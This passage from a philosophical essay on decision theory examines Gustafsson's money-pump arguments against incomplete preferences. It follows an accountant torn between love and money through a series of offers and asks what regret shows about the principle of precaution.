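If the accountant adopted weighting 1 and looked ahead, she would refuse every offer, because that weighting ranks A highest of the five outcomes. If she adopted weighting 2 instead, she would refuse the first two offers and accept the third, because that weighting ranks B highest. An agent who weighted love and money equally would be indifferent between A and B and could follow either plan. None of these agents would pay, because refusing every offer leads to A, which every weighting ranks above A- and A--.

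In the sweetening pump, she should take B at node 1 on all these weightings, and the general rule of precaution gives the same result. In the Precaution Money Pump, she should refuse to pay on all of them, but precaution requires her to pay. It would be strange if someone torn between two weightings had to do something that is wrong on both.

A defender of Completeness could use the same comparison to argue that gaps are irrational: people with complete, transitive preferences and foresight never pay the recruiter, while a person with gaps does if she follows precaution. But the comparison shows only that if paying is irrational, gaps and precaution can't both be rational. Someone who starts out more confident that the accountant may leave love and money unranked than that she must take B at node 3 should give up precaution.

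If she gives it up and isn't sure what she will do, the pump no longer forces her into a loss. Suppose she would toss a fair coin at every later node, and she compares her options by their expected scores on both weightings.

| Node | Accepting (weighting 1, weighting 2) | Refusing (weighting 1, weighting 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6, 5.4 | 6, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 4.8, 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.8, 3.2 | 4.4, 5.35 |
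| 1 | 5.4, 3.6 | 4.6, 4.275 |

She has a gap at every node, so she may pay at node 1 but doesn't have to. If she is instead certain that she will refuse all the later offers, refusing the first one scores 6 and 4, and she prefers that to paying. Her preferences don't require her to lose anything in either case.

### What this means for regret

Suppose she pays, and regrets it because she could have had A for free. If Gustafsson's premises are true, she can't reproach herself for not refusing, since refusing would have been irrational. Any fault would lie in the preferences that left her without a rational way to keep her money. The sweetening pump couldn't establish this connection between regret and Completeness. If the premises are false, she should have refused the recruiter's first offer, and her regret is about her choice to accept it.

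Gustafsson doesn't use the accountant's regret as a premise, though. The derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution relies on other principles where the souring pump relied on regret. He also rejects Loomes and Sugden's suggestion that people could avoid money pumps by never paying for something if they would regret having turned it down for free. He objects that in the souring pump the regrettable choice comes before the payment, so the agent has no reason to regret the payment itself. This objection doesn't apply to the recruiter's first offer, because the accountant gives up the chance of keeping A for free by paying. Someone who followed Loomes and Sugden's advice would refuse the offer, contrary to precaution.

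*Money-Pump Arguments* also mentions another reading of the original story about the professor. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may have meant only that she would regret any choice she made among the three posts, since she would always prefer one of the others. That could itself be a sign of irrationality. The accountant, by contrast, could take A or B if offered all five of the recruiter's outcomes at once, and she would prefer none of the rest.

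If a defender of Completeness relies on the general rule of precaution, the accountant's regret at A in the sweetening pump is about breaking that rule, so it isn't separate evidence against her preferences. If he relies only on Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, he can still run the pump with four offers, but that principle gives her no reason to regret keeping A in the sweetening pump.
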